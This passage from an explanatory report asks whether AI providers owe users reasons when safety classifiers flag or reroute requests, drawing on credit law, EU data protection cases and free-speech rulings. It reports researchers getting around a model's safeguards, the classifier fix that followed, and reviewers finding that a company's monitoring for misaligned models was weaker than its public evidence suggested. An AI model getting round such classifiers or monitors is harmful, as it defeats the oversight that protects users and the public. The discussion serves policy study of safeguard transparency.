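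The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, with effect from July 21. The agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes. Regulation B no longer recognizes liability for neutral practices that happen to hurt one group more than another. The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower. Lenders also face new limits on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Lawsuits are challenging the amendments, including one that civil rights and community groups filed on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

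None of the three changes alters the notice rules. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) lists these letters, legally called adverse action notices, among the parts left unchanged. But the notices may now be less useful as evidence. An applicant who learns that his postcode counted against him can no longer rely on Regulation B to argue that the factor disadvantages one ethnic group more than others, unless the lender chose it for that purpose. He would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, or rely on state law or, for a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act.

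In May 2026, the agency also dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Small firms can still get reasons for their own refusals, but regulators will have less data for spotting patterns across thousands of them. The reasons given to individual applicants can help explain the system as a whole only if someone collects them.

### A short notice for the programmer

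To write a similar notice for the programmer, the provider needs an equivalent of the four factors. It could extend the test behind the letter in the previous section by dividing the classifiers' full input into parts and removing each part in turn. Her original request scored 0.62, and the stronger model answers any request that scores under 0.50. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Part removed | Score without it | Drop |
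|---|---|---|
| Request for a file that reliably causes the crash | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Stranger's comment about an old break-in | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Rest of the crash report | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Question about the cause of the memory error | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Two parts stand out, and the notice could read:

> Our safety system sent this request to a weaker model. The principal reasons were that you asked for a file that triggers a crash and that a comment in the crash report you pasted describes a break-in. You can edit the request and try again, or ask us to review the decision.

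The notice is 50 words long, about a quarter of the letter's length, and no employee has to write it. The provider reveals no scores, weights or threshold. The notice is also better than the letter in one respect, because a provider that had to list every principal reason could not blame the programmer's own wording without mentioning the stranger's comment.

Some of the detailed rules for credit also suit AI safety systems. Many lenders score an application first and have an employee decide the borderline cases. If the employee refuses one of these, the reasons must come from both stages. A provider using the two-threshold design that Google tested for Gemini could likewise give reasons from both the probe and the language model when both contributed to the decision.

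The rule on counteroffers carries over less well. A lender that won't lend $9,000 may offer $5,000 instead, and if the applicant takes it, the lender owes him no reasons for refusing the rest. A fallback resembles a counteroffer, because the user asks for one model's answer and gets another's. If the programmer used the weaker model's answer, a provider could argue that she had accepted the offer. But unlike the applicant, who knows he is getting less than he asked for, she can't tell from a tidy answer that it has missed the cause of her crash. The provider would therefore have to include a safety notice with the answer, whether or not she uses it.

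### Where the comparison with credit fails

A lender decides which factors to score before anyone applies. The programmer's request has no such list, so the provider had to divide it into four parts afterwards, and a different division could have produced different reasons. Suppose the crash report contained the stranger's comment twice. Removing only one copy might hardly change the score, so the test would list neither as a reason, even if removing both would have let the request through. This can't happen with the car loan, because each factor has its own points and the lender adds them up.

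Formal work on counterfactual explanations suggests that the difficulty is general. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides these explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are short and informative, but sometimes there aren't any. Sufficient reasons always exist, but there can be very many, especially when each feature can take many values. Both kinds are generally too hard to compute except in restricted settings, and a long crash report in free text is far from such a setting.

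A provider could avoid the problem by writing a fixed list of reasons, such as "asks for working attack code" or "describes a break-in", and having a second model pick the ones that fit. The notices would be consistent, but they would give the second model's own reading of the request, which may have little to do with why the classifiers scored it at 0.62. The provider would in effect be choosing the closest reason on a form, which the CFPB told lenders in 2023 not to do.

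The reason may also lie in material that the user never saw. Credit law has long dealt with a similar problem, since people rarely know what is in their credit files. It requires lenders to name the company that supplied the report, so that the applicant can check it for mistakes. An AI provider could likewise name the file, web page or earlier conversation that contributed to the flag. That would help the programmer, who could then delete the comment from her crash report. Explaining the flag would be harder if the passage came from a colleague's document that she isn't allowed to open, because quoting the passage would disclose it. A right to correct errors wouldn't help with the stranger's comment, which may accurately describe a break-in that has nothing to do with her.

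The two systems differ most in their purpose. A lender wants to know how likely it is to get its money back. If the man with the car loan pays off his cards, he probably becomes a safer borrower, so the lender is happy to have his business and loses nothing by telling him what to improve. A safety system is supposed to stop misuse, and an attacker who deletes the sentence about the test file is as dangerous as before. The notice would help him as much as it helps the programmer. He can also try again within seconds, while paying off a card takes months.

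Regulation B lets lenders leave out how and why a factor counted, and a provider could do the same by writing "nature of the file requested" instead of "request for a file that triggers a crash". A vaguer reason is less useful to an attacker, but it is also less useful to the programmer, who would be back to guessing.

### The critique by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan

Short lists of reasons may be less useful than they look, even in credit, where they are well established. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that both kinds of explanation pick out a few features and withhold the rest, and that whether this helps anyone depends on assumptions that lenders rarely state or check.

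One assumption is that a person can change one feature without changing the others. Suppose the lender tells the man that he would have got the car loan if he had earned $6,000 more, which is worth 25 points. He finds a job that pays that much more and applies again. His income points rise from 55 to 80, but his points for time in the job fall from 20 to 0. The explanation was true, but following it raises his total by only 5 points, to 180, and the lender refuses him again.

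*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) offers a partial remedy. It defines a counterfactual explanation relative to the values of other features, so the explanation includes its assumptions about them. The lender would have told the man that he needed $6,000 more "with the same time in your job". That would have saved him from a pointless move, but it would also have revealed one more factor.

Barocas and colleagues also question how a lender decides which features matter most. To compare a shortfall in income with one in length of employment, the lender needs a common scale, which it usually takes from its own data. One lender might treat a year in the job as equal to $5,000 of income, and another as equal to $10,000. The two could then give the same applicant different reasons. Neither scale reflects how hard a change would be for him, and the lender doesn't know what else is going on in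 his life. He may want to leave his job for better health insurance, even if staying would help his credit.

They also consider models that change or behave oddly. A lender may retrain its model while the applicant is still saving up to meet the old standard. A model may also have learned to favor people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more. An applicant who reads "length of employment" in his notice would not know whether his was too short or too long. Similarly, the programmer might add that she has permission to test the site, but this could raise her score if the phrase appeared in the classifier's training data mostly in attackers' excuses.

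Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already proposed that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. The lender would have to approve an applicant who makes the stated change, even if it has since retrained its model. An AI provider could make a similar but limited promise, for instance that the edited request will pass for the next day, which would be long enough for most programmers. A promise without an end date would be reckless, because the provider may retrain a classifier to stop a new kind of attack that uses similar wording.

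Much of the critique is weaker for safety interventions than for loans. Someone who follows a lender's bad advice can lose a job or years of saving, while the programmer loses a minute if she edits her request and it's flagged again. She also knows better than the provider which edits she can accept.

The critique is more troubling about who chooses the reasons. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons justify a decision by naming what counted most, while counterfactuals advise people on how to get a different result. Such advice naturally favors whatever is easiest to change, so it can hide that a decision depended on something the person can't change, such as race. If the provider advised the programmer only to add a line about her employer, she would get her answer and never find out about the stranger's comment. A list of principal reasons is therefore better for someone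 who wants to contest a decision.

But the lender still draws up the list, and the applicant cannot check it. One remedy is to offer him several explanations, or a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues reply that enough of these would eventually reveal the model, which the short list was meant to avoid. The other remedy is to let someone else check. For the car loan, a bank examiner with the lender's scorecard could redo the subtraction in a few minutes. For lenders with more complicated models, PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, is giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI. To check the programmer's notice, someone outside the company would need access to both classifiers, the full text they read and the way the provider divided it up.

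## The view that the full account belongs to regulators and courts, in confidence

The programmer can't do that checking herself, and a provider would be unwise to let every user who asks do it. People who hold the third view would give the job to institutions that can keep a secret. The user gets notice and a broad category, such as "cyber". A regulator, a court or an appointed assessor sees the thresholds, the error rates, the results of attack tests and, if necessary, the record of a particular case. Under this confidential review, the people who examine the details may not publish them.

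The main argument for this view is that an explanation is of little use if nobody can check it. CK could not have told from the words "equal weighting" that they were untrue. Some faults also don't show up in any single case. If a system flags security professionals far more often than other people, none of them will learn that from their own notice. And if secrecy helps protect the safeguards, confidential review allows scrutiny without giving attackers the threshold. Banking already works partly this way, since supervisors work inside large banks and read files that customers never see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew that comparison in September 2026 when he promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

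### The duty to hand over the secret

Under EU data protection law, a company that wants to keep part of an explanation secret must give the disputed trade secrets or personal data to the data protection authority or a court rather than just omit them. The second half of the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what happens next.

The judges call this material "allegedly protected" because the company's claim that it is protected doesn't decide the matter. The authority or court then weighs CK's interest in knowing against the opposing interests and decides how much she may see. It can release all or part of the material, but no more than she needs for an effective remedy and a fair trial. She should still receive some information.

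The Court took this procedure from its 2023 ruling on a Swedish builder's staff records, where it had said that a judge may need to read disputed data before deciding whether the other side can have them. Austria's data protection law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected this rule because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case, so a national parliament can't fix the result in advance.

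The officials who read the material must keep it secret, even after they leave office. The EU's trade secrets directive lets judges limit access to documents and hearings to a small group and publish a judgment with passages removed, but the group must include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. Those rules are for lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, so they don't govern a case like CK's, but they suggest that European lawmakers saw no need to exclude one side completely.

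If this procedure covered the programmer's case, the provider would send the authority both raw scores, the weights, the threshold of 0.50 and the results of its removal test. An engineer at the authority, with no stake in the result, would rerun the classifiers on the same text. He could then confirm to her in writing that the two reasons in her notice were true and that the provider had left out nothing important, without disclosing the threshold.

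### The essence of the grounds

Courts have faced the same conflict over much more serious secrets. The Court of Justice decided one such case, *ZZ* (C-300/11), in 2013. Britain had refused entry on national security grounds to a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived there for years with his British wife. A special tribunal heard part of his appeal in closed session. A security-cleared lawyer, known as a special advocate, saw the secret evidence and argued on his behalf but could not discuss that evidence with him.

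The Court held that a state may withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger security, for instance by exposing an informant or a method of investigation. But it must still tell the person the essence of the grounds so that he can answer them. The state must also convince the judge that secrecy is necessary. If it fails and still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge decides the case on the disclosed material alone.

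The distinction between evidence and essence applies well to safety systems. The scores, weights and threshold are evidence, and the essence would be something like "you asked for a file that triggers a crash". The category "cyber" is too vague to explain the decision to the programmer, just as the words "national security" would be too vague for a traveler at the border.

*ZZ* binds states, and a poor answer to a debugging question is far less serious than exclusion from a country, so a defender of the third view can fairly say that the user is owed less. But security law is the best precedent for deciding cases on secret material, and even there the person affected is entitled to be told more than a category.

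### Loomis and the Houston teachers

In two well-known US cases, judges ruled on secret algorithms without first examining how they worked. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program's maker treated how it weighted its inputs as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed such scores as long as they don't decide the sentence and the report includes a warning to judges about their limits, including the secrecy. It noted that Loomis could at least check the answers and public records that went into his score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

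In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a school district used secret software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The teachers could not check their ratings for mistakes. A federal judge let their due process claim go forward. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions while keeping the trade secret protected. The district later settled the case.

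One court accepted the secrecy on condition that a warning was attached, and the other was prepared to end the use of the software. The European procedure also lets the judge read the secret. Both American cases rest on constitutional limits that apply to public bodies, not to an AI company. In a private lawsuit, though, a US judge can issue a protective order that lets only the lawyers and their experts read a trade secret. The court hearing the customers' claim against the programmer's employer could learn the threshold this way, and also her scores if the logs still exist.

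### What the law makes providers report

A court sees the details only after a dispute has started. Regulators can ask for information earlier, and California has required some since January 2026 under SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), such reporting lets the government monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities.

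The law lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. This is useful because readers can see that something is missing and an investigator can later demand it. Martinez notes in a law review comment that the law mentions only the developer's own trade secrets, so a company that has promised to protect a supplier's secrets has to argue that some other law requires the redaction. The company may break its contract by removing too little or risk a penalty by removing too much.

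The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models divides information in a similar way. Signatories with the most capable models give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on their safeguards and their limits. They publish a summary, from which they may omit anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Neither system does much for the programmer, because both are meant to prevent disasters. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A provider could comply with both systems without ever telling anyone how many harmless requests it blocks.

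### Eighteen days in June

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a confidential process can change a safety system. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, after officials learned of the Amazon researchers' report on getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

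Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do that too. The company still trained the new classifier, government researchers tested it, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

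A public process might have spread the technique before the new classifier was ready. Confidentiality also let the government test the repair itself rather than rely on the company's account. Anthropic has since promised to give officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and to share new safeguards for officials to test independently.

But the episode also exposed a bias. The government wanted to stop a bypass, and the fix caused more false flags on programmers' ordinary debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for those extra flags. Officials may have seen one in private, but nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone in the discussions was responsible for asking for it.

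### What reviewers found in the private version

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months, with some passages removed. The clearest evidence that it matters who reads the full version comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the August 2026 report to assess Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them.

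Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. But they called the report's argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version also persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That is a single case, and the review was not about the classifiers that check customers' requests, but the same thing could easily happen with them. A provider can publish three cases in which its classifier worked and withhold two in which it failed, and only someone who has seen all five can tell that the selection is misleading.

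A company can also mislead without withholding any examples. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, the company described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are true of 1.97, but a reader of the public version might have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

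Confidential review can also make a company change what it publishes. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used non-public material to assess the February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines already discussed in an updated review.

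In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access close to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

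The redactions were broader in METR's next large report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it was not free to discuss, but the public can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

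### Published error rates

If users have to rely on reviewers for the details, they need at least some numbers to judge the system by. Providers publish a few, but each is a share of a different total.

| Published figure | Share of what | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% | Sessions | How many of the triggers were false, and how many requests a session contains |
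| Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% | Queries | How many of the flags were false; anything outside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Fable 5's biology fallbacks fell by about 85% | Earlier biology fallbacks, in Anthropic's own testing | How many there were before |
| Fable 5's new cyber classifier blocks over 99% | Attempts to use one reported technique | How many more harmless requests it flags |
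| Claude's self-assessment caught 78%, with 1% false positives | Conversations, as a stronger classifier had sorted them | How often the stronger classifier was wrong |

Only the last row gives a false-positive rate, and that rate is for a check that runs after the model has replied. The significance of the 85% cut depends on how many harmless questions the old classifier flagged. If it flagged 400 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions, 60 would still be flagged after the cut, compared with 6 if it had flagged 40.

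The same results can look very different depending on the denominator. At a threshold of 0.50, the programmer's invented service flags 389 of 10,000 requests, and 297 of the flagged requests are harmless. The provider could truthfully announce that it flags 3.9% of all requests or 3% of harmless ones, and a critic could truthfully say that 76% of its flags are false. If users send ten requests in a session and the flags fall at random, about 33% of sessions contain at least one flag.

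A regulator with the logs could calculate all of these and also break them down by group. Suppose professional security testers sent 1,200 of the 9,900 harmless requests, and the system flagged 240 of those. It would have flagged 20% of the testers' harmless requests and under 1% of everyone else's, while the published figure for all users would be 3%.

Missed attacks are harder to count, even with full access. The service lets through 9,611 requests a day, of which 8 are harmful. If an examiner read 500 of them at random, the sample would most likely contain no harmful requests. Reviewers therefore have to attack the system themselves, as the government's researchers did with Fable 5, or look for unusual patterns in the records. The company may also not notice a fault for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month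 gap in a classifier for chemical and biological weapons that the company had previously missed.

### Whether the reviewers are independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

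Anthropic answers that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks there, only free use of the models. METR has also been more critical than one would expect of a captured reviewer. It found the February report's argument inadequate. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

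But this doesn't answer the point about authority. A reviewer whose access depends on an invitation has a reason to be careful, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. Anthropic had the right to stop publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, but readers learn such things only from reviews that are published.

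Statements about redactions help a little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. If every review had to include such a statement, and every company had to announce a review when it began, outsiders would at least know that a suppressed review had been started.

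A legal right of access is a stronger remedy. A European data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its tasks, and the company can't revoke that power. Public authorities are often short of people who understand classifiers, so they may have to hire the same experts who now work at companies' invitation. Those experts would still have friends in the industry, but they would no longer need a company's permission to see the information.

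Confidential review may also fail to help the individual. A regulator can find a 3% false-positive rate acceptable while the programmer still has a bad answer and doesn't know what to change. Supporters can reply that review can also cover individual cases. The procedure in CK's case starts with one person's complaint, and a special advocate can argue for someone who isn't allowed to see the file. Both are slow and expensive for a loss as small as the programmer's. They make sense for a rejected job applicant or a researcher who can no longer use a service, but hardly ever for one debugging question.

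For small cases like hers, what the reviewers are told to look for matters more. A body that is held responsible only for attacks will welcome every reduction in the threshold, because nobody will blame it for the harmless requests that get flagged. Its legal mandate could require it to measure and publish the rates of both missed attacks and wrongly flagged requests, even if the threshold stays secret. Security testers could then learn, for example, that the system flags one in five of their harmless requests, which none of them could have proved alone, and complain together.

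## The view that no general duty exists, and how far present law reaches

People who hold the fourth view think a provider has no general duty to give anyone reasons each time a classifier changes an output, even in a confidential review. They accept that particular laws can require explanations where a lot is at stake, as credit law does for loans, and they expect many providers to explain more than they must because customers like it.

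The programmer's case supports the view that no general duty exists. The classifiers scored a piece of text, not her honesty or ability, and anyone else who pasted in the same crash report would probably have got a similar result. Unlike a lender that refuses a loan, the provider has drawn no conclusion about the person asking. She can reword the question, take it to a competitor's model or ask a colleague. She might well have fixed the crash before a letter of explanation arrived.

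The user also agreed to the arrangement. AI services' terms generally let the provider refuse requests, and Anthropic's help pages describe its fallbacks. A translator can turn down a job without saying why. A user who dislikes the arrangement can cancel the subscription.

Parts of the case against a general duty are weaker than they look. Competing providers screen for the same dangers, so a request that resembles an attack may fail with all of them. And a provider that counts flags against an account is judging the user as well as the text. If a freelance security tester triggers the cyber classifier thirty times in a month and the provider's system suspends his account, that is a decision about him that he can't undo by rewording a question.

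### The free-speech objection

In the United States, opponents of a general duty can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make private parties speak. The main test so far has come from social media laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021, after their leaders accused large platforms of suppressing conservative views. The laws restricted the removal of posts and required platforms to explain removals to the users affected. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and another industry group sued both states.

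Florida required platforms to send written notice within seven days, with a "thorough rationale" for the decision and a precise account of how they had found the material, including any algorithms they used. Texas required them only to give the reason for the removal and a chance to appeal.

Both appeals courts applied a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It lets a state require a business to disclose plain facts about its services, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit kept Florida's explanation rule blocked in *NetChoice, LLC v. Attorney General, State of Florida* (2022). The judges noted that YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. A platform that failed to meet a standard as vague as "thorough" risked damages of up to $100,000 per claim, and the judges thought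 this would discourage platforms from moderating at all. They let Florida's other disclosure rules stand, as Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Strikes Down Florida Law* notes. One of these required platforms to publish their moderation standards.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas rule that September. It found no undue burden because the platforms only had to expand a complaint process they already ran. The two courts disagreed about whether moderation is speech, but their rulings on explanations are easier to reconcile because Florida's law required much more than Texas's.

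In July 2024 the US Supreme Court set both rulings aside in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. For the explanation rules, the lower courts would have to ask, service by service, whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression. The majority said that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected speech, but it didn't decide whether having to explain those choices is too great a burden.

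Two of the separate opinions are relevant to AI services. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that platforms already make similar disclosures to comply with European law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI model judge which posts are hateful, and a court could ask the same about a safety classifier.

Both appeals courts then returned the cases to the trial courts for the missing evidence. In *Speech Nirvanas*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) thought a final resolution was likely years away. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. That law required a system-level account, so the free-speech objection isn't limited to individual explanations. But the judges objected to forcing companies to take a position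 on contested subjects, and the number of harmless requests that a classifier flags is a different kind of information.

An explanation rule for AI services would also raise the question of whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that they are, in a lawsuit against the companion service Character.AI over a teenager's death. If they are speech, the outcome probably depends on how much the rule requires. A billion comments a quarter is about 11 million a day. Writing to each commenter would take some 230,000 full-time employees at ten minutes per comment, whereas software can put the model's name on every answer at almost no cost. The name is also a plain fact of the kind *Zauderer* covers, while "this could enable cyber harm" is partly an opinion. The First Amendment is therefore a serious obstacle to a duty to explain every flag in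 detail, and a much smaller one to a duty to give notice.

### Existing laws and three kinds of intervention

Even without a general duty, a provider may owe an explanation under one of several existing laws. The table applies them to one refused prompt, a switch to a weaker model, and the tester's suspended account. Each row is for a user who lives where that law applies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on platforms and other online intermediaries. The entries are based on the laws' wording and on cases about other services, so a court could disagree with any of them.

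| Law | One refused prompt | Switch to a weaker model | Suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No explanation, but a copy of stored data on request | The same, unless repeated switches seriously affect someone's work | Explanation likely, if the decision was automated and the account matters enough |
| DSA, Article 17 | Unlikely to apply | Arguable if the switch lasts | Reasons required, if the service counts as hosting |
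| California's rules on automated decisions | No | No | Rarely |
| Colorado's privacy and AI laws | No | No | Rarely |
| UK data protection law | No | Probably not | Likely, on much the same conditions as the GDPR |
| Consumer law | Rarely | Disclosure required if the downgrade is material | Possibly a refund, if the terms are unfair |

### A shadowban on X

According to EU guidelines, an automated decision "similarly significantly affects" a person under Article 22 of the GDPR only if its effect is great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behavior or choices, to have a long or permanent effect, or, at the extreme, to exclude people or discriminate against them. One refused prompt would almost never qualify, but a Dutch court found that five days of reduced visibility on a social network met the test.

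On October 11, 2023, Danny Mekić, who was writing a doctorate on automated decision-making, used X, formerly Twitter, to share a news report about criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for images of child abuse. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system, which selects posts by certain words, placed a hidden restriction, known as a shadowban, on his account. His name no longer came up as a suggestion when other users typed it, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him stopped seeing them in their timelines.

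X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users. When he wrote to the company, he got an automatic reply that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". On October 16 X reviewed the post, found nothing wrong with it and lifted the restriction, again without telling him. He had also asked for all the data X held about the restriction, and in November X referred him to its privacy policy. X's lawyers didn't tell him which post had led to the restriction until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

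Mekić brought two cases without a lawyer, one under the GDPR and one mainly under the DSA and his contract. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) decided the GDPR case on July 4. X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had chosen the system's settings. The judge rejected this because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict the account. An AI provider whose staff choose a threshold and leave the rest to the classifier would probably fail with the same argument.

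The judge gave two reasons for finding the effect significant. Mekić used his account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. X might also have reported him to NCMEC, an American organization that fights child abuse, which could have led to a criminal complaint and even kept him out of the United States. X denied reporting him, and the judge found too little evidence that it had, but still counted the mere possibility in Mekić's favor.

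The court accepted that X has to protect its platform and may restrict an account while it investigates. But it said X should have told Mekić about the restriction at once, along with the next steps and possible consequences, so that he could object. X also claimed that a full answer to his request would reveal trade secrets, but it hardly explained which ones or why. Mekić hadn't asked for the algorithm, and the judge said his request gave him no right to it. X had to give him the factors behind the decision, any reputation scores and labels on his account, and the contents of Guano, its log of actions taken on accounts. The judge set a penalty of €4,000 for each day past the one-month deadline.

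X offered to provide some of this in August 2024 if Mekić signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. He refused. The court later upheld the penalties because X could have complied but chose to give only limited information. X also released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on those redactions on April 14, 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the judges read the full notes and went through them section by section. X could leave out employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because people who run bots could exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond. X lost on its content labels, advertising labels and spam filter, where it had shown only a general risk. Claudia van Bruggen (2026), answering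 for the Dutch government in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, saw no new interpretation of the GDPR in the ruling. But she also concluded that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

In a case similar to Mekić's, a court in Ghent found that Meta had broken the GDPR and acted in bad faith by shadowbanning a user's personal accounts but not the paid advertising accounts. According to IRIS Merlin, the court stressed that its ruling doesn't automatically extend to other violations of Facebook's rules.

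### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had more obvious losses than Mekić. They wanted to know how the companies' systems assigned rides, set pay and picked out suspected fraudsters. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that they also hoped to use proof of close control by algorithm to help show that they were employees. At first they had limited success. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held, among other things, that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers didn't affect drivers enough for Article 22 to apply.

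The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three appeals on April 4, 2023, largely in favor of the drivers. One concerned drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), they received a notice that they had broken their contracts, and they lost a significant part of their income. Uber maintained that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The judges found no evidence that this review was much more than symbolic, so they treated the deactivations as automated decisions that Uber had to explain.

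The case against Ola concerned an earnings profile and the "fraud probability score" that the company calculated for each driver. A fraud score closely resembles a safety classifier's score, because it estimates misconduct and the company has good reason to keep the method from the people it scores. The court still ordered Ola to explain how it used the score and the profile. In the third case, the court reversed the 2021 ruling on matching and held that Uber's systems for assigning and pricing rides affected drivers significantly.

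Both companies invoked trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) summarizes the ruling as barring companies from using them to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. That summary is now too absolute, because the EU Court of Justice has since required courts to weigh the interests in each case, as it did for CK. Uber still didn't comply fully. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance.

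These rulings help the suspended tester. He earns his living with the account, as the drivers did, and the provider can't defeat his claim by having an employee click "confirm" on every suspension. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that German appeal courts disagree about whether producing a credit score is itself a decision when another company acts on it. The AI provider can't rely on that dispute, because it both calculates the score and suspends the account.

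It is less clear whether present law covers the switch to a weaker model. A biologist whose work depended on Fable 5 could argue that months of blocked questions had a lasting effect on her choices. The provider could reply that it treated everyone with a biology question alike and had decided nothing about her. Unlike Mekić and the drivers, she could also have used other models.

The programmer still has the ordinary right of access to her data, which CK also had and which applies whether or not a decision significantly affected her. If the provider stored the score of 0.62 with her account, she could ask for it, but she would get the number without the explanation that Article 22 decisions require. If she used her employer's account, she might have to ask her employer rather than the AI company.

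### Statements of reasons under the DSA

Article 17 of the DSA doesn't require a significant effect. It applies when a hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users at their request, restricts a user because it considers the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms. The service must then send a statement of reasons, which covers:

- what it restricted and, where relevant, for how long;
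- the facts and circumstances it relied on;
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content breaks it;
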